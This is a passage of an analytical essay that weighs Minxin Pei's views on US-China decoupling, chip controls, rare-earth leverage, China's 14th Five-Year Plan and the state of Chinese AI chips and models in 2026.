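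In his 2025 essay, Pei credited the restrictions with some effect. He wrote that the Trump administration showed little interest in talks until late April, when the near-embargo on trade and the loss of rare earths began to worry the president. Yet he judged China economically worse off than before Trump's return. Even after the truce that summer, the average American tariff on Chinese goods was 51 percent, up from 20 percent. He thought Xi had probably gained politically, but that China still had less room to escalate than the United States and that it was too early to know which economy would suffer less. A year later he wrote of China's "recent success in undercutting American leverage", but did not repeat the comparison of economic losses.

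The best evidence for that success is the US reversal on chip controls in 2025. As *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts, the Trump administration restricted chip-design software and Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules. By August it had allowed both again, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on minerals. In October, Semafor's *Why the US may have to sue for economic peace with China* concluded that Washington was losing its "escalation dominance", the ability to keep raising the pressure until the other side gives in. Brooks disagreed, because he thought China might be using rare earths only because the damage to its exporters had left it no other choice.

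A threat to cut off supplies also gives buyers a reason to look elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned two months before the April restrictions that China could gradually lose its leverage by using it, and Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, argues that American chip controls will outlast China's rare-earth leverage. Lewis makes the same objection to chip controls. Leverage lasts longer when a product is harder to replace, and advanced chips are probably harder to replace than rare earths because of the machines needed to make them.

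The episode supports part of Pei's case in a way he did not anticipate in his 2022 article. China could hurt the United States only because American manufacturers still bought its minerals. Full decoupling would have made China harder to threaten, but it would also have removed this leverage.

### How to tell who is losing more

Pei's claim concerns relative losses. China's economy is less than two thirds the size of America's in dollars, so the same dollar loss is at least 50% larger as a share of China's GDP than of America's. But a widening gap in GDP would not prove him right, because China's property slump and ageing population would slow its growth even without decoupling.

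Better evidence would come from the businesses most exposed to the dispute. Pei's case would be stronger if Chinese exports to third countries shrank, or kept growing while profits fell. It would also be stronger if Chinese AI companies released major models less often after the grace period for overseas data centres ends in mid-February 2027, while American companies kept their pace.

The critics' case would be stronger if Chinese chips and chip-making tools began to displace American ones in other countries. Lost sales in China are weaker evidence, since a chipmaker with more orders than it can fill will sell the same chips elsewhere. If American companies lost customers in India or the Gulf and cut their research budgets as a result, the controls would be reducing the lead they are supposed to protect. The critics' case would also be stronger if Washington loosened its chip controls again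 to maintain its supply of rare earths, as it did in the 2025 bargain.

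## Whether China can close its technology gaps under Xi Jinping

In *The future of American power*, an essay for *The Economist*, Pei (2021) expected China to make substantial though slower progress in technology despite American restrictions, because it had millions of well-trained scientists and engineers and would spend trillions of dollars on research within a decade. He thought full self-sufficiency unlikely. His stronger doubts are about what the effort will cost and whether it will make China more powerful, which are separate questions from whether China can catch up. A good Chinese chip could be ruinously expensive to develop, and even a cheap one might do little for an economy with heavy debts and an ageing population.

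### What the 14th Five-Year Plan promised

Pei's fullest account of Chinese technology policy is *Threading the Needle*, his 2021 essay on the plan. The plan's first chapter after the introduction covers science and technology, and most of the measures in it work through the state. The government would build new national laboratories, restructure existing ones, and encourage public institutes, universities and companies to share resources. It would judge state-owned companies on their research and require their research budgets to grow much faster than the national average. Large industry leaders, which the plan calls "dragon-head" firms, would join universities and suppliers in national innovation centres and take on the state's biggest projects.

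Pei found little new in the plan's measures on talent except the effort to attract foreigners. China hoped to become self-sufficient partly with their help. The plan offered them easier permanent residence, better pay, tax breaks and good schools for their children. It also promised research funds open to applicants from every country, and posts for foreign scientists in Chinese organisations.

In manufacturing, the plan kept the aims of "Made in China 2025", a 2015 industrial programme that had drawn much criticism abroad, but dropped the name. It encouraged companies to try the first Chinese versions of equipment, materials and software. Pei took this as a sign that Beijing wanted to gradually replace the Western technology its industries depend on.

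One of the plan's few firm numbers is its promise to devote at least 8 percent of all research and development spending to basic research, which seeks new knowledge without a particular product in view. Pei puts spending on basic research in 2019 at 133.5 billion yuan, or 6 percent, which implies a total of about 2,225 billion. Eight percent of that total is 178 billion, so the higher share alone would add about 45 billion yuan a year. Pei's figure of at least 50 billion makes sense if it is the annual increase and includes some growth in total spending.

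China's National Bureau of Statistics put spending on basic research at about 250 billion yuan in 2024, just under 7 percent of total research spending of about 3.6 trillion. The share had risen by less than one percentage point in five years and needed to rise by more than one in the plan's final year, so China almost certainly missed its target. Spending on basic research still grew by far more than 50 billion yuan, mainly because total research spending rose by over 60 percent. Pei correctly expected total research spending to rise faster as a share of GDP than it did between 2015 and 2019, when it went from 2.06 to 2.23 percent. By 2024 it was about 2.7 percent.

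### The contradictions Pei found

Pei describes the plan mostly neutrally and raises his objections at the end of the essay. He thinks the plan's main conflict is between openness and security. For most of the time since Mao, Chinese leaders had accepted some insecurity in return for the efficiency of trading with the world. Under the new plan, China would cut or limit its ties with the most efficient producers and invest in industries where it has no comparative advantage. Pei adds that Chinese leaders seemed oblivious to how others would respond. He expected supply chains to depend less on China as it replaced foreign suppliers.

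Electric vehicles are a good test of this argument. The plan named "new energy vehicles" as a strategic industry, and Pei now counts them among China's successes. Comparative advantage can change, and initially inefficient companies may become competitive if they have a large home market and time to learn. The same approach may work less well for chips, because the leading foreign companies keep improving and will not sell China their best machines.

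Pei also expected politics to undermine the plan. Ministries, provinces and state companies would compete for the money, and local governments would relabel dubious projects as essential to security. Funding would probably be spread thinly and awarded more for influence than merit. He particularly disliked the preference for large firms, most of them state-owned, and for state research institutions. He wrote that they had a disappointing record of innovation, whereas the most innovative Chinese firms were "invariably private".

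The plan also depended on consumers for growth. Household consumption fell from about 49 percent of GDP in 2001 to 40 percent in 2010, and had recovered to only 44 percent by 2018. To raise it, the plan offered measures such as paid holidays, duty-free shops and online shopping for rural areas, but Pei saw no specific policy for raising household incomes. Helping households would also cost money that the government needed for research, pensions, healthcare and the armed forces. Pei assumed growth of 5 to 6 percent a year over the coming decade, and slower growth makes these spending choices harder.

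Pei concluded that even success might be a "Pyrrhic victory". Chinese technology could suffer from what he calls the Galápagos syndrome, in which products develop in isolation and no longer fit the rest of the world. He thought Washington had already achieved a vital aim by pushing China into policies that would make its economy less efficient. That conclusion assumes that self-reliance hurts China more than continued dependence would have. Chinese leaders would disagree, since they expect the United States to keep using that dependence against them.

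### How Xi's rule affects innovation

In *The Economist*, Pei called the Communist Party China's biggest obstacle in the technology race. He argued that state companies waste resources, that private ones cannot rely on the rules, and that the party's arbitrary use of power would stifle Chinese technology companies more effectively than American sanctions. He thinks one-man rule makes this worse because the system becomes less able to reverse a leader's bad decisions.

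His main example was the ride-hailing company Didi. In his July 2021 column *China Is Killing Its Tech Golden Goose*, Pei described how Didi raised $4.4 billion on the New York Stock Exchange and came under a Chinese data-security review two days later. Within another two days, the regulator had ordered app stores to remove Didi, and the company lost nearly a quarter of its market value. The regulator then announced that any company holding data on more than one million users must pass a security review before listing abroad.

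Pei worried most about the effect on future companies. Foreign venture capitalists usually recover their money when a start-up lists overseas, so a party agency that can veto the listing makes them reluctant to invest, and the start-up loses their expertise as well as their money. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all relied on foreign funding as they grew, and Pei thought none of them would have existed if the review had been in place twenty years earlier. In a later interview, Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), he said that Xi had personally stopped the share listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. He contrasted this with Deng, who set broad policy and let capable people carry it out.

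DeepSeek's success is hard to reconcile with Pei's account. Its R1 model put Chinese AI at the global frontier in early 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China’s AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). DeepSeek is a private company, which fits Pei's view that Chinese innovation comes from the private sector. But its money came mainly from a Chinese hedge fund, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s innovation paradox*, so it did not need the foreign investors whose departure he feared. Alibaba has also recovered well from the government's $2.8 billion antitrust fine of April 2021, and now produces some of China's leading AI models and chips. The crackdown did not cripple Chinese AI, though it may have prevented other companies from starting.

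Pei also wrote in 2021 that the concentration of power had made self-correction "nearly impossible". But according to the Carnegie Endowment, after DeepSeek's success Chinese leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level party meetings and urged local governments to put AI to use faster. This looks closer to a correction and suggests that Xi can see when he needs private companies, though it gives them no legal protection and he could change his mind again.

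Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, thinks autocracies can innovate. In *How China achieved innovation without freedom*, Lind (2025) warns democracies not to assume that they will prevail. She sees China as a "smart authoritarian" state, which keeps political control while leaving enough room for business and science. She thinks Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates may find the model appealing.

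Much of this fits Pei's thesis. The party can give AI companies more freedom because it needs what they make and they are few enough to watch. Giving the whole economy the same freedom would require the harder reforms that he thinks the party will not attempt. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* finds that the state already treats the layers of AI differently, giving semiconductors the most support because they need so much capital and leaving big technology companies to develop Chinese software frameworks.

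Still, Pei's 2021 argument implied that party control would hurt the technology companies themselves. Five years later he described successful technology industries inside a stagnant economy. Party control may explain the stagnation, but on its own it does not explain why the AI and electric vehicle industries did not stagnate too.

### Chinese chips and AI models in late 2026

Pei has written very little about AI, so the recent evidence has to come from other sources. In his two main comments of 2026, the interview and his essay on grand strategy, he mentions AI only in passing, alongside electric vehicles, and does not discuss DeepSeek or any other AI company.

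The best models that anyone can download and run are now Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by some months. Chips are the weaker part of China's AI industry. In September 2026 Alibaba announced what it called the most powerful AI chip in China (Chan 2026, *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'*). Alibaba says the chip, the Zhenwu V900, has about three times the performance of its predecessor and is designed to train and run models with trillions of parameters (Zhang 2026, *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip*, *Global Times*).

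Alibaba compares the V900 only with other Chinese chips, so the comparison doesn't show how far it is behind Nvidia's. Mass production and sales are not due to begin until the first quarter of 2027. The number of chips that reach customers will matter at least as much as their speed, because model developers can partly compensate for slower chips by using more of them.

Chinese AI companies do not yet have enough computing power. On 6 December 2026 Yan Junjie, the founder of the AI company MiniMax, gave his own new model, M4, 50 points out of 100. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, report that he explained the score by calling limited computing power the biggest constraint. He had good reason to want more chips, but the admission was unflattering to his own product and appeared in a state newspaper that usually celebrates self-reliance.

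MiniMax responded by reducing the amount of computation its model needs. A language model normally compares each piece of a text with all the earlier ones, which takes a great deal of computation when the text is long. M4 skips most of those comparisons, so only about 0.2 percent of the data enters the calculation. MiniMax also used solid-state drives, which normally just store data, directly in the computation. Yan said that M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months. These gains show that a shortage can encourage good engineering, but American companies can adopt similar methods, and they still have far more chips.

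At the same event, a Huawei specialist described how MiniMax's models work with Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei had contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. This counts against Pei's prediction of a technological Galápagos, because Huawei is fitting its chips to software that developers around the world already use, and anyone abroad can run a downloadable Chinese model. The isolation he feared may be more likely in chip-making equipment, where China has to replace foreign machines it cannot buy.

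It is also hard to say when a country has become self-sufficient. An article in the China Leadership Monitor on China's goals for "indigenous innovation" finds that the term has no clear definition and that many high-technology companies are neither plainly Chinese nor plainly foreign. A Chinese-designed chip could still depend on foreign design software or machines. China can therefore report progress in replacing foreign products while still depending on important foreign inputs further up the supply chain.

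### What self-sufficiency costs

Pei thinks the trade war made China's leaders willing to spend more on technological self-sufficiency. He told *The Christian Science Monitor* that this goal was "aspirational" before 2018 and is now "existential", according to Claremont McKenna College. He added that they had given self-sufficiency an importance unseen since the end of the Mao era. If he is right, high costs alone will not persuade Beijing to stop, because leaders who believe the country's survival is at stake will accept a great deal of waste.

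Pei warned in a Bloomberg column that self-sufficiency would make China poorer and less secure, and argued that its costs were likely to be far higher than any possible benefits. His warning applied to a policy pursued "regardless of cost", as Claremont McKenna College quotes him. Most governments would pay something to avoid depending on a hostile supplier, so his criticism is strongest where Beijing tries to replace everything, including goods that it could safely buy from several countries.

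Nicholas Borst makes a more detailed case about costs in the China Leadership Monitor. He writes that the party had been developing homegrown technology for decades before Xi came to power, and that Xi greatly accelerated the effort as relations with the United States worsened. It has become a "whole-of-nation" campaign covering many parts of the economy. According to the journal's introduction to the issue, the costs in investment and lost efficiency "have ballooned", the long-term benefits remain uncertain, and there is a growing backlash from China's trading partners. Pei accused Chinese leaders in 2021 of ignoring this kind of foreign response.

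The evidence that the campaign has had a high economic cost for China is therefore fairly good, though nobody can say how much richer the country would have been without it. The claim that China has become less secure is weaker. According to the same introduction, China arguably fared much better in the trade war of 2025 than in the first one, and Pei accepts in his 2026 essay that China is less vulnerable than when the trade and technology wars began. So far China has gained some security by giving up efficiency, though Pei could still be right in the long run if slower growth eventually leaves less money for defence and research.

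### From technology to national power

By March 2026 Pei accepted the optimists' point that China was doing well in technologies such as AI and electric vehicles, but he told Democracy Paradox that these sectors would not bring back broad-based growth. He thought China's decline had already begun and the economy had been stuck since 2023. In August he wrote that stagnation would make it harder for Xi to narrow the gap with the United States in "comprehensive national power", a Chinese term for a country's combined economic, military and other strength.

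The reasoning depends partly on the size of the innovative part of China's economy, which Engelsberg Ideas describes as relatively small. The article says the rest of the economy suffers from stagnating productivity, wasted capital and weak household incomes. New technology raises a country's productivity only when ordinary businesses adopt it, and the article argues that this takes flexible institutions and good laws. An AI company in Hangzhou does little for productivity in an indebted province if the factories there cannot afford to change how they work.

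Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) takes the opposing view, though it accepts that these challenges are real. It adds "involution", the Chinese term for companies competing ever harder for shrinking profits, and reports the critics' point that innovation has yet to raise productivity. But it argues that the party has managed daunting problems before, and that other governments should plan for a China that grows more slowly and remains a major economic, technological and military power.

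In 2021, Pei expected China to have a much bigger economy, more advanced technology and stronger armed forces within fifteen to twenty years, but not to overtake America. He calculated that even if China's total GDP passed America's, its GDP per person would be only about a quarter as high. America would therefore have more left to spend on weapons and research after meeting its people's ordinary needs. Pei has since become more pessimistic about the Chinese economy, but this argument does not depend on the exact growth rate.

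Pei's argument leaves out that technology can give a country power without broad economic growth. Rare-earth processing is a small part of China's economy, yet the threat to withhold its products helped to change American policy in 2025. A Chinese lead in another product that rivals could not easily replace might have a similar effect, and better military AI could matter even if household incomes did not grow. Pei's argument is stronger for a long contest, which China would have to pay for year after year, than for any single confrontation.

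He also thinks much of the problem could be solved under different leaders. In the March interview he said that China could sustain growth with the right government policy because it has a large and dynamic private sector, many talented people, a hardworking population and, despite decoupling, close links with the world economy. But he thought Xi was very unlikely to change course, because that would amount to admitting that the old policy had failed. Pei expects large swings after Xi, and he suggested that the more damage Xi does, the more likely China is to turn back towards openness.
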